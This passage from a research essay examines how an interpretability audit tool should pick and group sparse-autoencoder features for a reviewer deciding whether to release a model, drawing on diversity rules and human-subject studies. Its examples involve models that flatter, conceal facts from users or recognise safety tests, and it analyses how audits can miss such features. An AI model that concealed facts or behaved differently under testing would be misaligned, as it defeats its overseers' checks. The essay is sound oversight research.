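A second labeller may not help much either. When two people took Paulo and Belrose's test on the same 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, and the larger language models also agreed closely with one another. The evaluators tended to struggle with the same features, so a second opinion may help least with the features the first labeller finds hard.

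A different kind of test is more likely to have different errors. If passages suggest that feature E is about concealment, and strengthening E makes the assistant hide facts, a labelling error alone can't easily explain both results. The tool could put both results in one entry, which would use less of the review budget than three similar labels.

### How many relevant features to aim for

Search researchers use a measure called n-call@k for lists that need more than one relevant item. It equals 1 if at least *n* of the *k* items are relevant and 0 otherwise. Chen and Karger's goal of at least one relevant result is the case *n* = 1. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, use this measure to work out what MMR's trade-off weight λ should be.

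Their model assumes that a query has one hidden subtopic and that an item is relevant if it is about that subtopic. With concerns in place of subtopics, *w*(*c*) is again the weight of concern *c*, and *u*(*i*, *c*) is now the probability that feature *i* is about it. The derivation has six steps:

1. Pick items one at a time, each time maximising the probability that at least *n* are relevant.
2. Notice that a new item can change the outcome only if exactly *n* − 1 of the earlier items are relevant. Its score is therefore

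   Σ w(c) × u(i, c) × P(exactly n − 1 earlier items are relevant to c), summed over the concerns c

3. Assume that each item is about exactly one concern and that all these probabilities are 0 or 1. The chance that none of a group of items is relevant then equals 1 minus the highest *u* in the group, which produces the "closest match" term in MMR.
4. Let *m* be the number of relevant items already picked, and count the ways of choosing *n* − 1 of them. This multiplies relevance by "*m* choose *n* − 1" and similarity by "*m* choose *n*".
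5. Divide both multipliers by their sum, which leaves n/(m + 1) for relevance and (m − n + 1)/(m + 1) for similarity.
6. Assume that *m* is about equal to *n*, because the rule is trying to find *n* relevant items. This gives

   λ = n/(n + 1)

The formula sets λ at 0.5 for one relevant item, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three, regardless of the list's length. This matches the intuition that a reviewer who needs more support should accept more repetition.

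However, the count in step 4 appears to be wrong when *n* is greater than 1. Suppose *n* is 2 and the two earlier items are both relevant. The probability that exactly one of them is relevant must be zero. Written out, it is

u₁ × (1 − u₂) + u₂ × (1 − u₁) = u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂

which is 2 − 2 when both values are 1. The count in step 4 gives 2 − 1. With the correct count, relevance and similarity have equal weight once the list has *n* relevant items, so λ is 0.5 for every *n*. The result for one relevant item is unaffected, but 0.67 and 0.75 are better treated as rules of thumb.

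The general idea still holds when the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is three features, and the weights and usefulness scores are those from the assistant example with the full list of concerns. The selection most likely to contain at least one useful feature is A (flattery), B (praise of the user's work) and E, with a probability of 0.79. The selection most likely to contain at least two is A, B and C (agreeing with opinions), with a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for A, B and E. Requiring two useful features therefore fills the list with features related to flattery, because that concern has the most strong features, and the reviewer approves the release.

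Several of the derivation's assumptions also fail for model features. The most important assumption is that each item is known to be about a single concern. A reviewer wants supporting features because labels are uncertain, but n-call@k counts three features with the same labeling mistake as three relevant features. A feature can relate to two concerns, and a model can have two faults at once. With a small budget and rare critical features, *m* may well be lower than *n*. If *n* is 2 and the list has one relevant item, step 5 gives a λ of 1, which removes the penalty for similarity.

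An auditor would therefore do better to select features for variety first, then look for separate evidence about any that alarm the reviewer, than to choose one λ to provide support for every concern. This avoids using the budget to confirm flattery the reviewer already expects.

### Showing a group as one entry

A compromise is to show similar features as one entry and let the overseer see the members on request. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a statistical version that replaces a cluster of similar variables with their average or another central value. SAEs also vary between training runs, and if different runs divide the same information into different features, a group of related features may be more reproducible than any one of them.

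Much of the recent work on grouping concerns attribution graphs, which map how features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Researchers combine related features into "supernodes", which can take one to two hours per graph by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do this from short descriptions of the features. The model grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, then merged or dropped groups. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, expanding the input from 50 features to the full graph raised the average number of grouped features from 27 to 208, but the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. A reviewer would then have about eight groups to look through instead of 208 features.

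The groups can also capture real steps in the model's computation. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may first identify Texas and then Austin. Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they responded to several related prompts. They tested the groups by suppressing those for one state and amplifying those for Texas. This made the model answer Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. Texas groups made by a human worked for 38 states, and random features worked for none. In other subjects, swapping one book's author for another's worked for 78% of pairs, but swapping one painter for another worked for only 19%.

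### What a group can hide

Many features don't end up in any group. For the Dallas question, Birardi and Paulo placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups and left out the other 61%. Patel and colleagues told their language model to leave out features with no meaningful connection to the prompt or output. That instruction is sensible for explaining an answer about Texas, but in an audit, a feature for recognising safety tests might seem unrelated to the prompt and still be the most important one.

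Minimum group sizes create a similar problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clustered SAE features by how well activity in one predicts activity in another, then dropped clusters with fewer than four members, leaving 814. The same minimum would remove all seven candidates in the assistant example, because the largest family has only three features. An audit tool should show isolated features as separate entries.

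A group's name can also be too general. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) prompts a language model for a "short, general" caption for each feature before grouping the features. Patel and colleagues applied their own method to about 200 addition problems to test how much detail survives. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by combining an exact calculation of single digits with a rough estimate of the total. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits in the question or to numbers in general. The groups were coherent, since another language model could pick a group's member from ten descriptions 87% of the time, but their names left out what a reviewer would need to know.

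A group can also contain features with opposite effects, and averaging over it could make two strong effects look like none. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped neurons by which words in the prompt activated them and which outputs they promoted. They often found neurons that responded to similar words but pushed the output in opposite directions. When a standard clustering method sorted the neurons into 16 groups, 14% of the pairs within groups were such opposites. Their method, which requires both the inputs and the outputs to be similar, reduced this to 0.1%.

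Even a well-formed group can have a misleading name. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led a version of Llama 3.1 to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group named "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the name suggests, but switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to zero. A reviewer who read only the names would probably assume both groups were safeguards.

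The number of groups also affects what the reviewer sees. Arora and colleagues set it by hand. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring SAE features, offers 10, 30 or 90 groups and lets the user examine individual features. With 90 groups, a dictionary of 65,536 features would average about 728 features per group. Being able to examine individual features doesn't help a reviewer who has no reason to look at them or no time to read them.

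In the assistant example, D (deception in fiction) and E would probably form one group. If the tool names the group after D, which has the higher relevance score, the reviewer may take it for harmless storytelling and never open it. A general name such as "deception" would be better, but the reviewer could still take it to mean fiction. The tool should label the entry with its most worrying member and indicate that the others may differ, for example "Concealing facts from the user; also deception in fiction". The reviewer would then see the critical feature without opening the group.

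## Do varied selections help people judge a model?

The arguments for and against variety have so far rested mostly on formulas and invented examples. To test whether variety helps real reviewers, researchers could give two groups the same number of items, ranked by the same relevance score, and apply a diversity rule for only one group. If that group made better decisions, variety would be the likely reason.

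Few experiments isolate the effect of variety. Most compare a varied selection with a random one, or also change the number of items. The studies of selective explanations and DISAGREEMENTS changed what people saw too, but neither tested variety. The items are usually words, game clips or advice about loans, so the results apply to SAE features only by analogy.

### Importance with and without variety

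Amir and Amir came closest to the ideal test. In the second of two experiments, 48 people watched five-clip summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Some summaries used HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips by importance alone, much as top-k does. Others used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which also avoids similar clips. A third kind used random clips.

The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them, earning 10 cents each time they picked the better agent. The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge the play itself. They all saw all three kinds of summary for all three pairs of agents. The table compares the varied clips with those chosen by importance alone.

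| Training games | Average scores | Odds of a correct choice with varied clips | Confidence with varied clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 2,262 and 2,732 | 4.2 times as high | Higher |
| 400 and 2,000 | 2,732 and 3,826 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 200 and 2,000 | 2,262 and 3,826 | No significant difference | Higher |

The one significant improvement was large. Varied clips made the odds of a correct choice 4.2 times as high, so if half the participants had chosen correctly with the ordinary clips, for example, about 81% would have done so with the varied ones. The improvement came on the pair that was hardest to tell apart. This makes sense because variety adds little when the most important clips already make the answer clear.

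Participants' comments suggest why the varied clips helped. People who saw them often mentioned that ghosts had caught the weaker agent, or that the stronger agent had eaten ghosts. A single clip could therefore change someone's choice, as a critical feature could change a reviewer's decision. This also makes the result fragile. Only the random summaries seem to have differed between participants, so the experiment tested just one varied summary of each agent, even though it included 48 people. Another batch of simulated games might have produced a varied summary in which the weaker agent was never caught.

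People shown the ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clips also did worse on the hardest pair than those in the first experiment, which made the varied clips look better by comparison. The varied clips' advantage was still significant when Amir and Amir combined the data from both experiments.

### Varied selections against random ones

Ribeiro and colleagues found that SP-LIME helped people choose between two classifiers, but they compared it only with random selection. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". The other was trained on a cleaned version of the posts, which left out many of the words that would not help elsewhere. The first classifier was more accurate on the usual test, posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% compared with 88.6%), so anyone who relied on that test would have chosen it. But on web pages from outside the newsgroups, it was right only 57.3%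 of the time, compared with 69.0% for the second.

The participants were online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six documents with the classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation limited to six words, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method, and the documents were chosen either at random or by a coverage rule, which made four settings with 100 people in each. People did well in all four, but with both explanation methods they did much better when the documents were chosen by the coverage rule.

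The fault in this test was common. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the documents, so six random documents would include it at least once about 77% of the time (1 − 0.78⁶). If a fault affected one document in a thousand, six random documents would include it about 0.6% of the time. The experiment therefore supports using coverage to find widespread problems, but provides little evidence about rare ones.

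In a second experiment, people tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten participants each read ten explanations of up to ten words and marked the words the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each participant, without the words that person had marked, producing ten versions. Five more people then did the same task for each version, giving 50 classifiers, and five more for each of those, giving 250. Participants took 3.6 minutes per round on average.

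When SP-LIME chose the documents, each sequence of three people removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 when the documents were chosen at random. The resulting classifiers were also more accurate on the outside web pages. People largely agreed about what to remove, since at least half of them selected 174 of the 200 words.

This task suits a coverage rule particularly well because each additional bad word that someone sees is another they can remove, and missing one does little harm. But a release reviewer gains little from finding 27% more minor faults if the selection leaves out the serious fault that should stop the release.

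Neither experiment included a top-k list, such as the six documents whose words had the highest total importance. SP-LIME differs from random selection by both favouring important words and avoiding repeating them, and either difference could explain the results.

The Pac-Man experiment, which also included random clips, gives a rough idea of how much importance and variety might each contribute. Compared with random clips, clips chosen by importance alone made the odds of a correct choice 3.06 times as high, and clips chosen by both importance and variety made them 5.15 times as high. Because odds ratios multiply, we can divide up the gain by comparing their logarithms, 1.12 and 1.64. By this measure, importance alone provided about two-thirds of the benefit. The two ratios come from separate statistical models and a single game, so the true share for SP-LIME could be quite different. But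 it would be a mistake to credit variety with all of SP-LIME's advantage over random selection.

A method can also look much better or worse depending on what it is compared with. In their first experiment, with 40 people, Amir and Amir compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with clips from the start of each agent's play. The odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.38 times as high as with random clips, but 12 times as high as with opening clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to judge, apparently because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

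Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on agents that learned to play Pac-Man from images of the screen. They trained one agent with the usual rewards for scoring points, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and a third with an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. They divided 133 participants into four groups. Two groups saw five clips of each agent chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw five random moments from its play, which tended to show common situations. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's move.

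Participants compared the agents' ability and chose up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to each agent. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

| | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random clips |
|---|---|---|
| Better agent chosen, no saliency maps | 70% | 54% |
| Better agent chosen, with saliency maps | 71% | 65% (difference not significant) |
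| Score for naming objects, no saliency maps | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Score for naming objects, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 0.73 |

Without saliency maps, people who saw the random clips did little better than guessing when they compared agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference on either measure. Which clips people saw therefore mattered more than extra detail about each clip. If the same is true of audits, designers of audit tools should improve how features are chosen before adding more information about each one.

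However, the two kinds of summary differed in importance as well as variety, so this study doesn't show which difference helped. The original importance measure compared an agent's best and worst moves. This didn't work in the new game, which had nine possible moves, because some moves did almost the same thing and the agents rarely tried others. Huber and colleagues compared the best and second-best moves instead. They also set the similarity threshold by eye, checking samples until they saw no obvious duplicates. An auditor who borrowed a selection rule from another model would probably have to make similar checks.

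### Several explanations against one

Counterfactual explanations, another source of evidence, describe a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision, such as asking for a smaller loan. Laugel, Jeyasothy and Lesot (2023) explain in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that some methods produce a diverse set of counterfactuals because users' needs are generally unknown and differ from person to person. IA-Select handles the same kind of uncertainty by using a list of concerns.

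Seeing several counterfactuals seems to help. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* reports a laboratory study in which 112 participants saw an explanation of why a model had judged a loan applicant unlikely to repay. Those who saw several counterfactuals understood the explanation better and were more satisfied with it than those who saw only one.

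The details are in a doctoral thesis, Bove (2023), *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*. The analysis covered 109 people with little or no knowledge of AI or finance. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw 23, and a third saw 23 with tools for comparing them. A questionnaire of 14 statements tested how well participants understood the explanation.

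One group saw 23 times as many explanations as another, so the study can't separate the effect of variety from that of number. Bove notes that the 23 were not necessarily diverse. One of the comparison tools was a button that reduced them to the most varied. It grouped the counterfactuals by which facts they changed, such as the size or length of the loan, and kept the one closest to the original application in each group. An audit tool could similarly group features by concern and show one from each group. But to find out whether variety helps a reviewer who can look at only three explanations, a study would have to compare three varied explanations with three similar ones.

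A second explanation may also fail to make up for information that the selection algorithm lacks. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as careers advisers to students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. The participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, and tried to get the student accepted as soon as possible. Some saw counterfactuals, while others saw reason codes, which are lists of the factors that most affected the decision.

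In the first experiment, a single counterfactual and the reason codes led to similar acceptance rates. In the third, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did. But the algorithm did not take the course timetable into account. When the timetable made the suggested courses slow to complete, students whose advisers had seen one or two counterfactuals got in later than those whose advisers had seen reason codes. Most advisers who saw counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those who saw reason codes more often considered speed as well.

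The second counterfactual seems to have helped with the goal that the algorithm could represent, but not to have solved the problem that it couldn't. Even the help is uncertain, because no experiment directly compared showing one counterfactual with showing two. A list of features that neatly covers flattery, dishonesty and bias could have the same effect on a reviewer, who may concentrate on those three and spend less time thinking about what else could be wrong.

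### When similar items work better

For some tasks, a less varied set is more useful. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw a digit, the model's prediction and three examples of the predicted digit, and judged whether the model was right. It was wrong in half of the 36 cases.

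One group saw the three examples that the model considered closest to the digit. The other saw three typical examples, which were more like one another. People who saw typical examples judged correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the closest examples, and took 12.9 seconds per case instead of 15.7. The benefit came mainly from noticing the model's errors. On a five-point scale of how correct the model's answer seemed, the group with typical examples rated its mistakes 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for the other group. Both groups rated correct answers almost the same.

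The likely reason is that the closest examples can make a mistake look reasonable. If a model classifies a badly written 4 as a 7, the closest 7s will tend to be odd ones that look a little like a 4. Showing three ordinary 7s makes the mistake more obvious.

The study varied both how typical and how similar the examples were, so it does not show that repetition itself helped. But it does suggest that variety should depend on the task. Someone checking whether a feature really responds to concealment may learn most from three typical passages, but looking for other problems in the model requires a different feature.

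*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested deliberately repeated explanations. Its 207 participants learned to predict a model's judgments about who earned more than $50,000 a year. They first worked through 40 cases with feedback, made up of eight sets of five similar people shown in random order. One group saw a separate counterfactual for each person. A second group saw counterfactuals with the same target values for everyone in a set, such as a 50-hour working week and a bachelor's degree. A third group saw these repeated explanations with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

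All the participants then predicted 40 new cases without help, and the more varied explanations had no measurable advantage. Accuracy was 81.6% after separate explanations, 83.9% after repeated ones and 83.2% after repeated ones with a hint. The overall difference between the groups was not significant. A separate test found a significant upward trend from the first group to the third, although the third group's average was slightly lower than the second's. Participants had already been right about 80% of the time during training, so there was little room for any explanation to help.

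The order of the cases may also have mattered. In all three groups, people tended to be more accurate on a set of similar cases when those cases appeared close together. This evidence is weak because there were only eight sets, but it is a reason for tools to place features about the same concern next to each other.

### What people prefer and how confident they are

Some of the evidence that searchers like varied results comes from a very small study. Goldstein and Carbonell gave five undergraduates nine search tasks and two search methods, without telling them how either worked. One method ranked documents by relevance alone, and the other used MMR with λ at 0.5. Four of the five students chose MMR for a final search. If none of them had a real preference, four or more would still choose MMR about 19% of the time.

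The fifth student chose relevance ranking because "it tends to group more like stories together". Three of the five realised that the two methods were good for different things, and one described using MMR to find a topic and relevance ranking to find more documents about it. This matches the two-step search that Goldstein and Carbonell recommend, though they acknowledge that the study was too small to show whether MMR helped people find more things or find them faster.

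People may prefer one kind of summary without making better decisions with it. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared video summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with summaries written by a language model that had read a text record of 50 attempts at a task by each agent. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent out of three, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds on any of the three questions. On one question, people who had read the written summary were significantly more confident.

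Instead of a few chosen features, the overseer could be shown a written summary, in which a language model describes the patterns across hundreds of labels. In the study, experts accepted most of the points in the written summaries (average precision 0.82). But one summary included the claim that the agent frequently checked for walls, and none of the experts who had watched that agent agreed. In an audit, a false statement like this could hide a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist. The language model would also have to leave things out, so the selection problem would remain.

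Confidence was unreliable in the Pac-Man study too. For the easiest pair of agents, varied clips made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it omits. This could be a greater risk with varied selections, because three features about different concerns look more like a complete review than three features about flattery.

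People can also undervalue what helps them. Ford and Keane found that typical examples improved people's judgments but not their ratings of how helpful the examples were. Participants in the internship study consistently liked reason codes least, even though these led to earlier acceptance when the timetable was a problem. A company that asks reviewers which selection rule they like could therefore choose the wrong one. Measuring how often reviewers catch known faults would be a better way to choose.

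### Tests with planted faults

None of these experiments planted a single critical item and compared how often people found it with and without a diversity rule. Two of the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues used planted faults, but each lacked part of this design.

The first experiment used simulated people. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to a set of product reviews. In the data used to train and check the classifiers, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the final test data, the words were useless because they were equally common in both classes. The simulated user had to choose between two classifiers that looked equally accurate at first but differed by at least five percentage points on the final test. It identified every artificial word in the explanations it saw and chose the classifier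 that seemed to depend on them less.

Over 800 runs, SP-LIME did much better than random selection when the user saw only a few explanations. This is encouraging for overseers who can review only a few features. But the average review contained one or two of the artificial words, so the user had many chances to find some of them. The simulation also assumed that people recognise every fault they see, and an artificial word is much easier to recognise as a fault than a vaguely labelled feature.

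The second test used a single fault and real people. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it misclassified as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to the prediction, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

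The test shows that students who have taken a machine learning course can recognise a serious fault when explanations point to it. But they all saw the same ten photographs, which the researchers had chosen to include revealing mistakes, so the test doesn't show whether a diversity rule would have found those photographs. Several of the explanations presumably pointed to snow, so the students may have noticed it partly because it was repeated. The test doesn't show whether they would have noticed it if it had appeared only once.

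These are separate questions, and a good experiment would measure both. If a reviewer never stops a release without seeing the critical feature, then

P(stops a faulty release) = P(feature is shown) × P(stops the release, if it is shown)

Researchers can measure how often each rule selects the critical feature by planting faults in many models, without any participants. Measuring how often reviewers act on that feature once they see it requires people, because the answer may depend on what else is on the list. Suppose top-k shows the critical feature for 60% of faulty models, and reviewers who see it act on it 90% of the time. A diversity rule shows it for 80% of the models, but without related features to support it, reviewers act on it only 70% of the time. Reviewers then succeed on 54% of the models with top-k and 56% with the diversity rule, so the 20-point advantage in showing the feature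 shrinks to 2 points.

Such a study would need more people than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% at the usual significance level, it would need about 170 reviewers in each group. It would also need many different models, so that the result did not depend on one lucky selection, as it may have done with Pac-Man. In some models, the critical feature should closely resemble a harmless one with a higher relevance score, as E (concealing facts from the user) resembles D (deception in fiction) in the assistant example. A diversity rule is most likely to do harm in such cases. Other models should have no planted fault, to check whether an unusual but harmless feature leads reviewers to stop a release they should have approved.

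## What repetition and longer lists do to a reviewer

Diversity rules assume that a repeated feature wastes the reviewer's attention and that a new feature takes no more effort to read than a repeated one. Neither assumption is obvious, because a repeated feature may take only a moment to read, while a new one may take much longer to understand. Repetition could also make reviewers too sure of their conclusions, which would be worse than wasting their time.

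Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, mostly with people and recently also with language models in place of people. None of these experiments used SAE features, and neither did the studies of varied selections.

### How long a new idea takes to read

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. (This study is separate from Lage's work on summaries of an agent's actions.) Participants used short sets of rules to answer questions about imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. The rules linked either an alien's mood and the weather to the food it wanted, or its symptoms to the drugs it needed. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation followed the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would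 change the answer.

The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed the answers of only 367. They excluded everyone who did not get every question right in at least one of two practice sets, and six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. The results therefore describe people who could already follow the rules fairly well.

The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer for each addition to the rules.

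| Addition | Extra time, food | Extra time, drugs | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds | In one setting |
| One more term in each line's outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds | In one setting |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds | In both |
| One more repetition of the terms describing the alien | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds | In neither |

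A new concept was a combination of facts that other rules relied on. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which reports an earlier experiment by the same group, gives the example of defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". In that experiment, new concepts also slowed people down much more than repeated terms did.

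None of the additions had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time can't do this and might make more mistakes instead.

If features behave like these rules, a budget that counts features overstates the time a reviewer spends on repetition. Suppose a new feature takes a minute to read and a near-copy of an earlier one takes 15 seconds. In three minutes, a reviewer could read three unrelated features, or two unrelated features and four near-copies. In the assistant example, A (flattery), B (praise of the user's work) and E (concealing facts from the user) would take 2 minutes and 15 seconds, because B is a near-copy of A. Replacing B with F (legal boilerplate) would raise the total to three minutes. A tool could therefore set the budget in minutes and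 choose the features that add the most per minute.

But repeated terms are only partly comparable to redundant features. A reader immediately recognises the word "rainy" when it appears again, whereas "flattery" and "praise of the user's work" may look like separate findings until the reader has read about both. Repetition in the rules also slows the reader for a different reason, since the more rules a term appears in, the more the reader has to check to find the one that applies.

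More importantly, the rule sets in the repetition experiments always had six lines, however often terms were repeated, so repetition never pushed anything else out. On a list of three features, a repeated feature takes the place of another. The experiments measured how long a repetition takes to read, but not the value of what it replaces. They also made novelty look more useful than it often is, because participants needed every new concept to find the answer. A reviewer may spend a minute on a new concept, such as legal boilerplate, and learn nothing that affects the decision.

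The results also do not show that repetition adds no time. The p-value for the drug setting implies that each repetition could truly add anywhere from nothing to about five seconds, which is close to the time a new concept adds.

Lage and colleagues found that people worked more slowly when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name than when each rule spelled the concept out. The difference was about 8 seconds with the food rules and 13 seconds with the drug rules. The researchers had expected the named concepts to make people faster. A tool that gives a group of features a short name and uses that name throughout its report could slow the reviewer down in the same way. Repeating the full description might be better.

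### When more detail hides a mistake

Extra information can also stop people from noticing something in plain sight. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed weights and added the results.

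In the first experiment, some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight facts. Within each group, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimate. The two models gave the same rounded estimate for all but one apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, so the experiment varied how much people saw of the model while keeping what they knew about the apartments the same.

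The model greatly overpriced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Anyone who noticed this should have given a much lower price than the model.

People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. This held in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and in a second, with 750 participants and lower prices typical of the United States. For the other odd apartment, which had two bathrooms, seeing the weights didn't significantly affect how far people moved away from the model's estimate in either experiment. The number of facts the model used had no strong effect on whether people corrected its mistakes.

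With ordinary apartments, people who saw the longer list of eight weights were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's estimate in both experiments. Their own prices were also furthest from that estimate and had the largest errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appeared in two separate samples.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Another possible reason is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own price, and those who saw the weights may have guessed high and stayed close to that number. People who saw the weights still did worse in the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants and left out the guess, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.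 When a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

Asking people for their own view first may also help. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights did not make them significantly worse at correcting its mistakes. This gives some support for having a reviewer record which concerns seem present, absent or uncertain before looking at any features. However, the researchers designed this experiment to measure how far people follow advice, and only suggested afterwards that estimating first had helped.

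In an audit tool, the amount of detail about each feature may matter as much as the number of features. Example passages, steering results and match rates all help a reviewer check a label, but together they could distract the reviewer from what the label implies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internal details until the user asks for them. An audit tool could similarly show a short description of each feature, then show the evidence on request. It could also flag a surprising combination, such as a feature for concealing facts being active in an answer about product safety.

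### Confidence from overlapping evidence

Repetition can make people more confident when it should not. In a 1973 experiment, psychologists asked people to predict students' average grades from pairs of aptitude test scores. Participants learned that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were unrelated. They were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whether the predicted grades were high or low. They should have been less confident, because a second test that largely repeats the first adds little evidence.

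The psychologists' explanation was that people feel confident when the evidence is consistent. For example, people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. Correlated tests give consistent results more often than uncorrelated ones. The psychologists called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity, and observed that it often persists even when people know about it.

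In the assistant example, a reviewer who reads A, B and C (agreeing with opinions) would see a consistent picture of a model that flatters people. The reviewer might then feel well informed about the whole model, although the three features reveal almost nothing about its honesty. Telling the reviewer that the features overlap might not correct this, since the participants in the 1973 experiment knew which tests were correlated.

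A related mistake is correlation neglect, treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people make this mistake, with large differences between individuals. The paper gives the news media as a common source of correlated information, since many outlets may retell the same story.

For example, suppose four experts estimate the risk that a model conceals facts. The first expert's estimate is 20%, and the other three would each say 0% if asked alone. But each of those three hears the first estimate, averages it with their own and reports 10%. The four original estimates average 5%, while the four reports average 12.5%, because all four reports include the first expert's estimate.

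Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's neglect on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. In the main experiment, the 47 people who received correlated reports had a median score of 0.68. Someone with that score would put the risk in this example at about 10%. Among 47 people who received independent reports, the median was 0.05, so most people's difficulty came from the overlap rather than from averaging numbers.

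Paying people more for good answers barely helped. When participants with correlated reports earned an average of €19 instead of €10, the median score was still 0.65. The median was 0.39 in a separate robustness test and 0.00 in a simpler version of the task, though individual scores in the simpler version still varied widely. People can therefore allow for overlap when the problem is simple enough, which is a reason to keep a reviewer's list short and to state any overlap directly, for example by noting that B is active on nearly the same passages as A. Stating the overlap might reduce double-counting even if the feeling of confidence remains.

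The size and direction of the error can depend on people's other mistakes. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) shows that correlation neglect alone always leads people to overvalue correlated evidence. This may not happen if they also believe the evidence is more precise than it is. A designer who corrects for double-counting, for instance by reducing the weight of similar features in an overall risk score, should therefore test whether reviewers double-count in that task.

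The usual argument against repetition is that a near-copy wastes a place on the list. These experiments suggest that it may also mislead the reviewer about the features already there. Three features with the same labelling error could convince a reviewer that a harmless model is deceptive, and three overlapping features for careful, honest answers could convince them that a deceptive model is harmless. A larger review budget would not remove this risk, because it remains even when the list is long enough to include everything.

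### The effect of irrelevant features

Choosing varied features can also weaken a reviewer's judgment, because the features that differ most from the rest of the list may be irrelevant. People often give strong evidence less weight when irrelevant details accompany it. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley presented evidence for it in 1981.

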